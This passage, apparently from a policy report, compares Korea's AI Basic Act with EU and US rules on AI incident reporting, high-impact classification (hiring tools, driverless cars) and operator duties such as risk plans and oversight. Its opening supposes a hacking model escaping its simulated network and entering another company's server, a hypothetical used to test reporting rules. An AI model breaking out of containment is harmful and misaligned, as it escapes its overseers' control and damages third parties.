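Suppose the hacking model breaks out of its simulated network before release and enters another company's server. The draft notice defines risk "throughout the AI life cycle", according to the Korean version of BSA's comments (the English version omits the phrase). This suggests that incidents during development count. But the Act defines a developer as a business that develops *and provides* AI, so a company could argue that it has no duties for a model it has never supplied to anyone.

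The same uncertainty affects AI that a company builds only for itself. 조 reports in *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의* that Korea's main business federation asked the ministry in October 2026 to clarify whether operator duties apply when staff or affiliated companies use such a system. The federation reasonably wants ordinary office tools left out. Exempting all internal use would be more dangerous, because developers usually run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them.

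The EU Act excludes research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. A provider might argue that a test on a simulated network falls outside that exception, even if the model entered a real server. Signatories of the Code could less easily argue this, because the Code covers serious incidents throughout a model's life. California's reporting duty applies whether or not a model has been released, and the largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

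Near misses mostly go unreported. If the hacking model's filter fails for a weekend and no attacker notices, no risk has materialised under the Korean draft and none of the EU's four results has occurred. The Code calls for data on near misses only where they may be connected to a serious incident. Yet a near miss can reveal the same weakness as an accident, which is why pilots in the United States have been able to report theirs confidentially to NASA since 1976. BSA worries that too many reports would make the important ones harder to spot. A developer could avoid that by counting its near misses and sending the regulator a short summary every quarter, which is how often the Korean guideline already recommends updating the risk assessment.

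Some harm never appears as an event. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 5,000 women and passes 18 per cent, when a fair tool would have passed 20 per cent. A hundred women lose an interview, but none of the 4,100 women rejected can tell whether she is one of them. An employer with only 100 female applicants would see 18 pass instead of 20, which could easily be chance.

The maker could find the pattern by pooling its customers' results. Under Article 73, the discrimination could then be a serious incident, and possibly a "widespread infringement" with a two-day reporting deadline if it affected people in several member states. But the two days begin only when the maker becomes aware of the incident, and no deadline requires it to run the analysis. Because incident reporting works poorly for harm that nobody has noticed, the duties on monitoring and risk management would have to require regular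 checks.

### Reports so far

There is little public evidence that AI incident reporting duties have produced reports. In Korea, one would expect no reports, because there is a grace period on investigations and the government said in January that no model was covered.

New York's duty has not started, though *"중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고"…美 뉴욕, 첨단 AI 기업 감독 본격화* (김, 2026) described the state's first steps towards supervising large developers in November. The EU duty for the most capable models has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office does not appear to have published a count of incident reports. California may provide the first official evidence, because its Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about critical safety incidents every year from 2027. A low number of incidents in California would be hard to interpret, because the definition probably excludes even the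 Medicare intrusion.

Australia's experience with data breaches suggests that incident reports might arrive late. Its privacy law requires organisations to notify the regulator of serious breaches "as soon as practicable". iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an audit of the agency whose portal the OpenAI agent entered. The agency notified the regulator of 165 breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25, including 117 that it reported 50 or more days after becoming aware of them.

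The duty produced notifications, but most came late. Some of the delay may reflect the time it takes to assess a breach, and one agency's record cannot show how AI developers will behave. BSA proposes the duty's wording, "as soon as practicable", for Korea's final incident report. A fixed limit longer than 15 days, with extensions on request, would give developers time to find the cause without letting them choose the date.

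## Deciding whether a use of AI is high-impact

A Korean supplier has to decide before launch whether its system is high-impact. Under Article 2 of the AI Basic Act, a system is high-impact if it is used in a listed field and could seriously affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. It is usually easy to tell whether the field is listed, but much harder to judge whether the potential effect is serious. The ministry reads the seriousness condition so narrowly that it expects almost no current service to qualify.

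### The ten fields

The ministry's January 2026 determination guideline describes which systems would count as high-impact in each field. The right-hand column follows Park's summary of the guideline.

| Field in Article 2 | Systems that count under the guideline |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Fully automated electricity supply |
| Drinking water production | Fully automated water supply |
| Provision of healthcare | Services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene |
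| Medical devices | Devices in class 4, the highest risk class |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain facilities |
| Biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests | Certain uses |
| Judgements that significantly affect a person's rights or duties, such as hiring and loan reviews | Fully automated hiring; certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
| Transport | Cars at automation level 4 or above, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, and certain traffic systems |
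| Decisions by public bodies that affect citizens | Certain fully automated decisions on eligibility, ranking and costs |
| Assessment of pupils, from pre-school to secondary school | Level tests, school records and exams in primary and secondary education |

The field depends on what the AI is used for, not on the industry of the company using it. In his column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), the lawyer Lee Keun-woo gives the example of a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI, which places that AI in the hiring field. On the ministry's reading, the duties would still fall on the tool's supplier. Lee also thinks the words "such as hiring and loan reviews" could cover staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting.

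A supplier judges how serious a risk is by considering how many people it could reach, how grave and frequent the harm would be, what a malfunction would do, and how much people really intervene. For decisions about individuals, Eichen adds whether life or safety is at stake, whether the decision substantially changes someone's rights, and whether the harm can be undone. For example, a wrongful arrest is harder to put right than a wrongly rejected loan application, which might be easy to reconsider.

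The guideline has no formula for weighing these factors. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), the draft version also listed a system's positive effects and its "social acceptability" as factors for suppliers to consider. Acceptability is a poor guide to risk, because the public may accept a tool only because nobody has noticed its mistakes.

### How far human review takes a system out

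Shortly before the Act took effect, the ministry's AI policy chief, Kim Kyeong-man, told reporters that only systems running without human involvement can be high-impact, according to ZDNet Korea. Under this rule, tools that recommend job candidates or help with loan reviews are outside the category because a person makes the final decision. A ministry official told Kyunghyang Shinmun the same about hiring.

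The ministry's own guideline exempts fewer systems than Kim's remarks suggest. According to Eichen, a system is generally not high-impact if someone with proper authority substantively reviews its output before deciding, but it is more likely to be high-impact if the review is only a formality. Human review makes no difference for medical devices, which are judged by their class. In Park's summary, the entry on school exams does not mention automation, and loan reviews count when AI "significantly" affects them, which can happen even when a loan officer is involved. A bank that relied on Kim's remarks could therefore find that the guideline covers its credit-scoring tool.

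The Act's definition refers to judgements or *evaluations* with a significant effect on someone's rights, and doesn't mention automation. A score that a loan officer nearly always follows fits that wording reasonably well, so a judge could read the category more broadly than the ministry does.

Exempting a use of AI from high-impact status because a person reviews its results is also hard to reconcile with Article 34, which requires suppliers of high-impact AI to provide for human supervision. If the supplier of a fully automated hiring tool complies by having a recruiter examine every result, the tool stops being high-impact, and the supplier no longer has to explain its results or keep records. The problem is smaller where supervision means watching the system and being able to stop it, as with an automated water plant. Park argues that this kind of supervision suits systems that threaten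 safety, while decisions about people's rights need a person to take part in each one.

### The supplier's review and the ministry's answer

Article 33 requires the supplier to review whether its system is high-impact before providing it. The supplier may also ask the ministry to confirm the result. When the ministry opened an online desk for these requests in January 2026, it told businesses in a notice to reach their own conclusion first and to ask only if they still needed confirmation.

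Lee points out that the duty to review applies even if a company concludes that its AI is not high-impact. The company should record which AI it checked, which fields it compared that AI with, and why it considered the impact too small. Without that record, it can't prove that it did the review. He advises companies buying AI from others to secure a contractual right to the developer's conclusion and supporting documents.

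A request to the ministry includes outlines of the product and its training data. The minister can consult a specialist committee before answering. Lee warns that a reply takes a long time and that the ministry can extend the period, so companies should allow for the delay in their launch schedules. Article 33 does not forbid a launch while the request is pending, but a company that launches then won't know which duties it owes. A free support desk can advise companies while they wait, but it doesn't decide whether a system is high-impact.

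Eichen notes that the ministry's answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court. A company told that its tool is not high-impact would have a good defence if the ministry later tried to fine it, but a rejected applicant who sued could still argue that the ministry was wrong. The answer also presumably covers only the product the company described. If the company told the ministry that recruiters read every application, then later added automatic rejection, it would need to review the tool again.

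By mid-September 2026, the ministry had received only about ten requests for a formal ruling, according to Seoul Shinmun. The support desk had received 461 online queries by the end of that month, but the Electronic Times reported that 212 of them concerned transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content. The low number of requests isn't evidence that companies find the criteria clear, because they have little reason to ask for a ruling when fines are suspended and officials have said publicly that almost nothing qualifies as high-impact.

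### The EU's lists and exceptions

The EU classifies a system mainly by its provider's intended purpose. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or its use.

Annex I covers products. It lists EU safety laws on goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices. AI is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass an assessment by an outside body before sale. Annex III lists uses in eight areas:

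- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential services, such as public benefits and credit
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system with an Annex III use can still escape the category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 6(3), it must meet at least one of four conditions:

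- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- it improves work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the wording
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files

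None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, as many tools that assess people do. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, reliability or economic situation.

The provider makes the initial classification in the EU as well. If it relies on an exception, it must document its reasons before putting the system on the market, show them to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have dropped the registration requirement, but the Council and Parliament agreed in May 2026 to keep it. Once the postponed rules apply, researchers and civic groups will be able to see many of the systems whose providers claim an exception, whereas a Korean supplier that concludes its AI is not high-impact can keep that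 conclusion in its own files.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose 400 people apply for five jobs. A tool scores and ranks their applications. The recruiter reads the top 40, interviews 15 and chooses five.

The recruiter makes the final decision, so the tool is outside the Korean category under Kim's rule. But nobody has read the other 360 applications, so the ranking alone decided the outcome for those applicants. Lee contrasts a tool that corrects typing errors in CVs with one that scores and ranks candidates, which in effect determines who is rejected. He adds that a manager's name on the approval form will hardly help if the manager just copied the ranking. An interface with only an "approve" button may even be evidence that the review was a formality.

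The recruiter could read all 400 applications, but at five minutes each that would take more than 33 hours, compared with less than three and a half hours for the top 40. The employer would then lose most of the benefit of buying the tool. Customers therefore have a strong incentive to review less than the guideline assumes.

The maker has to classify the tool before selling it, but the classification depends on how each customer will use it. Even if the maker designed the tool so that nobody could reject an applicant without opening the file, or required careful review in its contracts, it couldn't tell whether a recruiter had read a file or merely clicked on it. Only the employer knows how its recruiters work, but under the ministry's reading, the employer has no operator duties. A cautious maker would therefore treat the tool as high-impact.

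The answer is clearer under EU law, because Annex III expressly covers AI meant to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The tool ranks people by scoring how well they are likely to do a job, which is profiling, so its maker cannot use the exception for AI that only prepares for a human assessment. The tool is therefore high-risk regardless of how many files the recruiter reads.

| Hiring tool | Korea | EU |
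|---|---|---|
| Corrects typing errors in CVs | Not high-impact | Not high-risk |
| Ranks applicants; the recruiter reads every application and decides | Not high-impact | High-risk |
| Ranks applicants; the recruiter reads only the top 40 | Not high-impact according to the ministry's briefing, but probably high-impact under its guideline | High-risk |
| Rejects applicants without human review | High-impact | High-risk |
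| Infers applicants' emotions from video interviews | Depends on the recruiter's part in the decision | Banned, apart from medical and safety uses |

The ministry seems to have expected some hiring tools to count as high-impact. Its guideline on operators' duties, in a version written before the Act took effect, includes a worked example from recruitment, though the example may have been meant only for fully automated tools.

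### A driverless car

A car at automation level 4 drives itself on specified roads and under specified conditions. The Korean government wants to bring such cars to market in 2027, as 박 (2026) reported in *레벨4 자율주행 상용화 초읽기…車보험은 '미비'*. A level 4 car meets both Korean conditions for high-impact AI, because it operates in the transport field and can kill a pedestrian it fails to recognise before anybody can intervene. The ministry gives this example when reporters ask what high-impact AI might be.

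However, a high-impact system does not always have to meet all the operator duties for high-impact AI. Park notes that the Enforcement Decree exempts self-driving cars, the ministry's main example of a high-impact system, from some or all of these duties if they comply with the relevant sectoral law. The same applies to self-navigating ships, nuclear facilities and digital medical products.

The EU reaches a similar result. The AI Act lists EU vehicle-approval law in Annex I, which makes the car's driving system high-risk. But cars are in a separate part of the annex, with aircraft, ships and trains, and most of the Act's duties do not apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules under vehicle law. By contrast, AI that manages a city's road traffic comes under Annex III if it is a safety component, and its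 provider then has the full set of high-risk duties.

Leaving cars to vehicle regulators makes sense because they already test brakes and steering and can require recalls, but it works only if the vehicle rules are ready. Classifying a driverless car as high-impact does not settle who pays the victim of a crash, and on 1 December 2026, 박 reported a warning from the National Assembly Research Service that Korea lacked adequate standards for dividing that liability. The service wanted the law to define the duties of everyone involved in operating such a car and to link those duties to insurance.

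In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why autonomous vehicles should not be labeled 'high-risk AI'* (2026), a lawyer at the Korean firm LIN argues that Korea copied its list of high-impact uses from the EU's 2021 draft, which predates ChatGPT, and that nobody can define the uses of general-purpose AI in advance. This argument has some force for chatbots, which customers can use for almost any task, but it is weak for self-driving cars, because the use and main danger of cars were obvious long before anyone automated them.

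### Why the two categories differ so much in size

SBS reported in January 2026 that the ministry estimated about 1,800 Korean businesses come within the Act's scope, but the ministry expected only vehicles at level 4 and above to count as high-impact at that time. The European Commission's impact assessment for its 2021 AI Act proposal assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. That figure was rough and applied to a draft without the Article 6(3) exceptions, but it shows that the Commission planned for many high-risk applications.

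Most of this gap comes from how the EU and Korea treat human review. Their lists of fields explain little of it, since both include hiring, credit, education and medical devices. In the EU, a provider of a high-risk system must make effective human oversight possible, but having a person in charge normally doesn't change the classification. In Korea, having a person in charge can take the system out of the high-impact category. Since most businesses that use AI for important decisions still have an employee sign off on them, the Korean approach excludes most of the systems that the EU list was written to cover.

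Park describes this as a deliberate strategy. As criticism of the Act grew, the ministry narrowed the Act's scope through guidelines instead of asking the National Assembly to amend it. This was quicker, but it left the Act's broader wording in place.

### Too vague or too narrow

Businesses complained about the high-impact category before the Act took effect. At a parliamentary hearing in February 2025, the chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association asked the government to define the regulated systems clearly in the Decree, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. In its comments on the draft Decree, CCIA (2025), an American technology trade body, listed the scope of high-impact AI among its serious concerns. Surveyed startups called the designation criteria a burden, and ITIF argued that designation would add paperwork without making companies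 more accountable.

Kim Kyeong-man answered that the category prepares for future risks and that nothing in use now really falls under it. He also pointed to the support desk and the grace period, and conceded that the Act was not perfect. This is a fair reply to the charge of overregulation, but it doesn't resolve the vagueness. A startup's loan-scoring tool is excluded under Kim's remark but may be included under the guideline, and the statute could support either view. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* records that the ministry published the guideline on 22 January 2026 and adopted a revised version a week later.

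Civic groups think the law covers too little. Kim Ha-na, who chairs the digital information committee of the lawyers' group Minbyun, told Kyunghyang Shinmun that the Act fails to guarantee the rights of people affected by AI. She also wants it to prohibit some uses, and cites the EU's ban on AI that works on people's subconscious. Adding fields to the high-impact list would not ban any uses, because classification only requires a supplier to manage the risks of its system. If an interview tool claims to read honesty from facial expressions but cannot, better records and a complaints channel will not make it fair.

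The ministry is wary of adding to the Act. At a forum in the National Assembly on 31 March 2026, its head of AI safety and trust support, Choi Woo-seok, said that regulation has to be designed carefully because it is hard to undo. ZDNet Korea reports that he also asked whether new rules belong in the AI Basic Act or in existing laws in areas such as education and medicine. Sectoral laws could ban particular practices, and the officials who enforce them know the field better. But each ban would need its own bill and its own ministry to support it, and until those bills passed, Korean law would lack bans that the EU put in a single article.

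The civic groups have the better case on scope, because the only systems likely to fall in the category are largely exempt from its duties, so it protects hardly anyone today. Businesses are right that the category needs to be clearer. The ministry could address much of both complaints by setting a minimum standard for human review in the Decree. For example, the Decree could say that a hiring tool falls outside the category only if a person examines each application before rejecting it. More tools would then count as high-impact, but their makers would be able to tell which ones.

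### Proposals to change the list

At the first meeting of its working group on the Act, on 25 March 2026, the ministry outlined possible changes to five main provisions, including adjusted high-impact criteria and a new definition of "deployer".

Members of the Assembly want to go further in particular fields. In the summer of 2026, Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten colleagues introduced a bill on people already in work. According to 안, it would add to the high-impact category AI that significantly influences decisions on job placement, task allocation or personnel management, and it would protect both employees and other people who provide labour. The EU's list already covers much of this, including AI that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or traits.

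An earlier bill from Kang Kyung-sook, on AI in education, would define AI used to assess students as high-impact and provide for an impact assessment. Korea already lists assessment in schools among the uses that can count as high-impact. The bill would matter most if it made any AI used for this purpose high-impact, so that a supplier could no longer argue that the effect on pupils was too small.

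The problem with the ranking tool could also arise under Jeon's bill. The bill covers AI that influences a decision, but a guideline that still required full automation might exclude scheduling software if a manager approved the rota. Even if the software counted as high-impact, the employer that assigned the shifts would still owe no duties. The proposed definition of a deployer may therefore matter more to workers and job applicants than any new entry on the list, provided that the Assembly also gives deployers duties.

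## Risk plans, explanations, oversight and records for high-impact AI

Article 34 of the AI Basic Act requires a Korean supplier that concludes its system is high-impact to run a risk management plan, explain the system's results, protect users, assign people to oversee the system, and keep records. The Act describes each duty in a line or two. The ministry's non-binding guideline on operators' duties adds detail and divides the work into 23 tasks for developers and AI-using operators. The table summarises this division, and its last column comes from Article 27 of the Enforcement Decree.

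| Duty | Developer | AI-using operator | What each must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Finds and treats risks from the design, data and training | Finds and treats risks in actual use | Main points, including policy and organisation |
| Explanation plan | Documents how the system works and what data trained it | Decides what to explain and answers requests | Main points |
| User protection | Designs the system safely and tests it | Tests it in its real setting, handles complaints and guarantees users' rights | The protection plan |
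| Human oversight | Decides when people should intervene and builds the means to do so | Applies those criteria and can pause the system | Name and contact details of the person in charge |
| Records | Documents its measures and keeps the evidence for five years | Same | Nothing |

Operators can post this information on a website or at their place of business. They can leave out trade secrets, as the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim also notes in its *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

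The ministry can see more information than the public can. According to Eichen, developers and AI-using operators must each prepare a "safety and trust document" covering all their measures and give it to the ministry on request. Officials could therefore ask for the risk assessments behind a published summary, the overview of the training data, safety test results, or the schedule of human inspections.

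### Managing the risks

The guideline describes risk management as a cycle in which an operator makes a plan, identifies the risks, judges how severe and frequent they are, treats them, and uses the results to improve the plan. The operator can treat a risk by removing the feature that causes it, making harm less likely, monitoring the risk, or accepting it if it is minor. For a hiring tool, the developer might discover that the training data included few older applicants. A reseller might learn from complaints that the tool misreads CVs in a new format.

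Each operator appoints a team or a person as independent of the development staff as possible to manage risks. A small company can give the job to an existing employee. The guideline also calls for an independent internal evaluation or outside certification for businesses above a certain size, which it does not define.

Operators choose their own method for scoring risks. One example in the guideline, from Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, gives each risk one to three points on each of three scales and multiplies them, for a maximum score of 27. The scales cover how well the AI follows its goals and human values, when the harm would appear, and how many people it would reach. A fault that could kill one patient gets one point for reach, so it cannot score more than 9. The association designed the method for general-purpose AI. An operator that relied on it alone would underrate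 medical risks, because none of the scales measures how badly someone could be hurt.

Another example in the guideline is the responsible scaling policy proposed by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. A developer with such a policy decides in advance which capabilities it can manage safely and when it must pause. The guideline's own checklist for risk plans has no item for conditions that would make operators stop.

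Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a similar cycle, and the Korean guideline lists the matching EU paragraphs beside its own tasks. But an EU provider must also test its system before sale against measures and thresholds it has already defined, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. Under the Korean guideline, operators should *try* to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The guideline includes testing as part of user protection but sets no standard for passing.

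Suppose the maker of the hiring tool appoints a team, keeps records and plans to compare the tool's results for men and women every six months. The first comparison, made after launch, shows that the tool passes 18 per cent of women and 20 per cent of equally qualified men. The maker should now address that risk, but it can plausibly claim that it was already operating a risk management plan, as the Korean Act requires. The EU would require a comparison of this kind before launch. If the maker had decided that women's pass rate must be at least 95 per cent of men's, the tool would fail because the rate is only 90 per cent of men's, and the maker would have to correct the tool before selling it.

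However, the maker chooses the threshold and could have chosen 85 per cent. European technical standards should narrow that choice once they are complete. Until then, the EU provider must show that the system passed a test, but has considerable freedom in designing it.

### Explaining a result

Under Article 34, an operator's explanation plan must cover the AI's final result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data, as far as this is technically feasible. The developer records the format, quantity, source and preparation of the data, and decides how much of this to share with customers. The AI-using operator then works out which explanations users need and publishes the procedure for requesting them. The guideline suggests explaining individual decisions when they substantially affect someone's rights, but a general explanation of the system is enough for less important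 results.

In one of the guideline's examples, a user asks why a tool that analyses chest X-rays rated a disease as likely when other tests disagreed. Customer service passes the request to the company's AI staff, who retrieve the image and the analysis log and check which features the tool relied on. The company replies that the image contains an unusual shadow resembling those in images from confirmed lung cancer patients. It warns that the tool is less accurate for rare diseases and advises the user to consider the patient's other clinical information before concluding anything. The user is evidently a doctor, and the example includes no explanation for the patient.

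Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider must give the deployer instructions that make the system's output understandable. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers most uses listed in Annex III, including hiring.

Korean applicants and borrowers have some rights under other laws. The guideline points out that the Personal Information Protection Act lets people refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects them, or ask for an explanation of it. The Credit Information Act has a similar rule for automated credit assessments. But if a recruiter glances at an AI score and then rejects an applicant, the decision is not fully automated. The EU right would still apply, because it covers decisions a person makes based on the system's output.

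### Who guarantees users' rights

The user protection duty covers tasks from collecting data lawfully to handling complaints after launch. The last task is to guarantee users' rights, and the two most detailed English summaries differ on who must do it. Eichen assigns it to the AI-using operator, which must tell users what data it processes, let them suspend use or object to a decision, and arrange compensation. The table in Park's article assigns it to the developer, but the text later assigns it to AI-using operators.

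The guideline's answers to common questions support Eichen, since they make the AI-using operator responsible for a procedure through which users can object or ask for an explanation. A human expert might then review the decision, or staff might use the AI's logs to explain it. The entry in Park's table is therefore probably a mistake. This doesn't affect a maker that sells directly to customers, because the ministry considers it both a developer and an AI-using operator. But a developer that supplies its system only through other companies should not have to run a complaints procedure for their customers.

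The EU requirements closest to Korea's user protection concern the system itself. Article 10 requires training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements protect a job applicant as much as the employer, because a more accurate tool makes fewer mistakes about both strong and weak candidates.

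### People in charge

For human oversight, the developer decides when a person should step in and builds error detection and an emergency stop. The AI-using operator applies the developer's criteria and must be able to pause or restart the system. Both carry out regular inspections. The developer trains AI-using operators, who teach users what the system can and cannot do.

According to the guideline, a company can appoint an existing employee to oversee the system instead of hiring a specialist, provided that this person has clear authority to intervene at once and knows when to do so. The guideline does not require anyone to watch the system around the clock.

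The plan and the system are harder to separate here, because an emergency stop either works or fails. Article 14 of the EU Act similarly requires the provider to build a system that people can understand, override and stop. The EU and Korean Acts differ more on who does the overseeing. Article 26 of the EU Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On the ministry's reading of the Korean Act, an employer using a hiring tool has no such duty. The overseer named on the supplier's website could disable a faulty version of the tool, but could not supervise another company's recruiters.

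### Records and proof

Korean operators must keep evidence of their measures for five years, on paper or electronically. The ministry provides a standard form but also lets companies refer to documents they already have. The Decree does not specify when the five years begin. If they begin when a company writes each document, the company could discard its original risk assessment while the system is still on sale.

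In the EU, a provider must finish its technical documentation before sale and keep it for ten years after placing the system on the market. Annex IV requires the documentation to cover the system's design, data, risk management and human oversight measures, and to include dated and signed test reports. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing and testing the AI, managing data, and holding managers and staff accountable. Korea's rules on a risk management team cover some of the same duties in much less detail.

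| Korea | EU provider | EU deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Risk management and testing (Art. 9); quality management (Art. 17) | Monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a risk (Art. 26) |
| Explanation plan | Instructions for use (Art. 13) | Explain decisions to affected persons on request (Art. 86) |
| User protection | Data quality (Art. 10); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Use suitable input data; inform workers and people subject to decisions (Art. 26) |
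| Human oversight | Build in the means of oversight (Art. 14) | Assign competent people (Art. 26) |
| Records for five years | Technical documentation (Art. 11) for ten years (Art. 18); automatic logs (Art. 12) | Keep logs for at least six months (Art. 26) |
| None | Conformity assessment (Art. 43) | None |
| Effort to assess the impact on rights (Art. 35) | None | Fundamental rights assessment for some deployers (Art. 27) |

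The documentation shows how the provider built and tested the hiring tool, while the logs may show what it did with one application. If an applicant is rejected in March and complains in October, the employer may already have deleted the logs, because the EU's minimum retention period is six months. Under the Korean guideline, developers should store outputs in a form that others can analyse, but the five-year retention rule covers evidence of the operator's measures and does not clearly cover every result the system produces.

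Korea has no equivalent of the EU's conformity assessment, and a Korean operator only has to document what it did. Before selling a high-risk system, an EU provider must establish that the system meets the requirements, sign a declaration saying so and affix the CE mark. The provider of a hiring tool makes this assessment itself, while some biometric systems and many regulated products must be assessed by an outside body. Self-assessment is a weak check on a dishonest company, but the signed declaration gives an authority a specific claim to test.

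### Relying on the developer's work

Like the draft, Article 27(3) of the final Decree lets AI-using operators rely on the supplier's measures for risk management, explanations and user protection if they do not substantially change the system. They must still arrange their own human oversight and keep their own records.

Eichen reads the provision narrowly, as requiring the AI-using operator to incorporate the developer's measures into its own procedures and add whatever its customers' circumstances require. The Decree is more lenient, because the operator *counts as* having carried out the measures, and the guideline describes the rule as an exemption. But the exemption covers only what the supplier has done. If the developer of the hiring tool tested it on applications in Korean and the reseller sells it to a company that recruits in English, the reseller would be unwise to rely on those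 tests.

The reseller can ask the developer for the documents it needs, and the developer must try to cooperate. This right is weak if the developer is a large foreign company. In the EU, a provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, with an exception for some open-source components. A Korean reseller would benefit from putting the same terms in its contract with the developer.

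An AI-using operator becomes a developer if it changes a system so much that the system is no longer essentially the same. Under the guideline, this depends on changes in performance, safety, purpose, field of use and reliability. In its one clear example, a company that builds a high-impact system on a general-purpose model becomes the developer of that system. Eichen adds that it matters whether the original developer could have foreseen the change, and that a company that outsources development may still count as the developer if it controls the design.

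Article 25 of the EU Act has a similar effect on businesses that substantially modify a high-risk system or give another system a high-risk purpose. It also covers a reseller that puts its own name on a high-risk system, and it specifies that the original provider is no longer the provider of that system. The Korean guideline identifies the new developer but does not clearly release the original developer from its duties.

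Compliance with a sectoral law, such as the rules for self-driving cars or digital medical products, can also count as compliance with Article 34. The guideline separately compares the AI duties with more general laws on privacy, software and network security. It describes a privacy officer's job as very similar to an AI risk team's, but privacy law does not cover a water system failure or a tool that misjudges an exam. A company can combine the two jobs, but should not assume that its privacy compliance satisfies Article 34.

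### Assessing the effect on people's rights

Under Article 35, suppliers of high-impact AI products should "endeavor" to assess each product's effect on people's fundamental rights before providing it. A supplier that makes no assessment faces no order or fine, according to Park. The main incentive to do an assessment is public procurement, since state bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have one.

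The ministry's impact assessment guideline divides the work into preparation, the assessment itself and follow-up. The supplier identifies the people and groups affected, especially vulnerable ones. It then works out which constitutional rights are at stake, how serious the effects could be and how to reduce them. It can reuse a comparable EU assessment and documents prepared under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

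In the EU, the assessment is compulsory but applies to fewer uses. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance. These deployers must notify the authorities of the results. A private employer that buys a hiring tool usually falls outside the article. Korea asks the supplier of such a tool to try to assess its effect on rights. The EU does not require a separate assessment from anyone, but the provider's risk management must cover fundamental rights.

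Park thinks Korea has assigned the assessment to the wrong company. A supplier seldom deals with the people its product affects, so it has to imagine how customers will use the product. He has a point, since a welfare office knows which applicants struggle with online forms and its software supplier may not. But the supplier knows more about the model's errors, so a good assessment needs information from both.

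Park reports that, from 28 February 2027, a separate Korean law on AI and data in public administration will require public bodies that deploy AI to assess its impact. That is about nine months before the EU's postponed Article 27 applies.

### Users and affected persons

Park's broader complaint is that the Korean Act protects business customers when it should protect the people the AI affects. Article 34 requires a plan to protect "users". The ministry reads this to mean that a supplier must protect the hospital or railway company that uses its system, while patients and passengers are "affected persons" rather than users.

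Shin & Kim show in a second newsletter that the same distinction applies outside the high-impact category. A company that makes films with OpenAI's video generator is a user, even though it sells the films.

Park compares AI with environmental hazards. A law on dangerous chemicals protects both the factory that buys them and the people who live nearby. A hospital or a large employer can also negotiate compensation in its contract, and often has more bargaining power than a start-up selling it software. Park suspects that the ministry's history as a telecommunications regulator contributed to the confusion. Telephone companies have considerable power over their customers, but AI suppliers usually have much less.

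The statute supports him on user protection, but he goes too far in calling the impact assessment the only rule that protects affected persons. Article 34 requires all five measures for the AI's "safety and trustworthiness", and a system is high-impact because it could harm *people's* lives, safety or rights. Under the guideline, operators should therefore look for risks to people in general and consider whether one group gets the benefits while another bears the harm. A risk plan for the hiring tool that covered only the employer's losses would not satisfy the duty.

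The Act is also less restrictive about who receives explanations than Park suggests. Article 34 does not specify the recipients. The limit to users comes from the ministry's notice, as quoted in the guideline. The ministry could therefore extend explanations to job applicants by changing the notice, without the National Assembly amending the Act, although Article 34(2) lets it only recommend that operators follow the notice.

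The guideline's advice on user protection is already meant to make up for the Act's wording. Where the user is not the person the AI affects, suppliers should design their protection measures with affected people in mind and consider those people's opinions every quarter or half-year. Park objects that these requests have no basis in the statute, and a court that reads "user" literally could agree with him. A job applicant would then have to rely on a recommendation made to a software company they have never dealt with.

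### Duties that developers cannot perform

Park also argues that the ministry has given developers work that only the business using the AI can do, including real-time monitoring, collecting feedback and regular checks. Much of this looks manageable under Eichen's breakdown, in which the developer builds the means of monitoring and uses feedback to improve the system, while the business using the AI receives the complaints. Park also lists error detection and an emergency stop, but those are largely design work, which the EU also expects the provider to do.

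His objection is stronger for a maker that the ministry also counts as an AI-using operator. That maker has to test the hiring tool in its actual setting, prevent uses beyond its intended functions and train the people who use it. The employer controls the setting and the staff, but under the ministry's interpretation it has no duty to give the maker access to either. A maker can ask for access in its contract, but a start-up selling to one of Korea's largest employers may not get it.

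Contracts do not help when a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Under the guideline, developers should give AI-using operators information and training, but Park points out that a developer that puts its model on a public site such as Hugging Face often cannot tell who those operators are.

How serious this problem is depends on what the model is for. If a start-up turns a general-purpose open-weight model into a hiring tool, the guideline is clearer than Park suggests, because it makes the start-up the tool's developer. The company that published the model has not provided AI for a listed use, so Article 34 is better read as giving it no duties. It would still be useful to state this explicitly.

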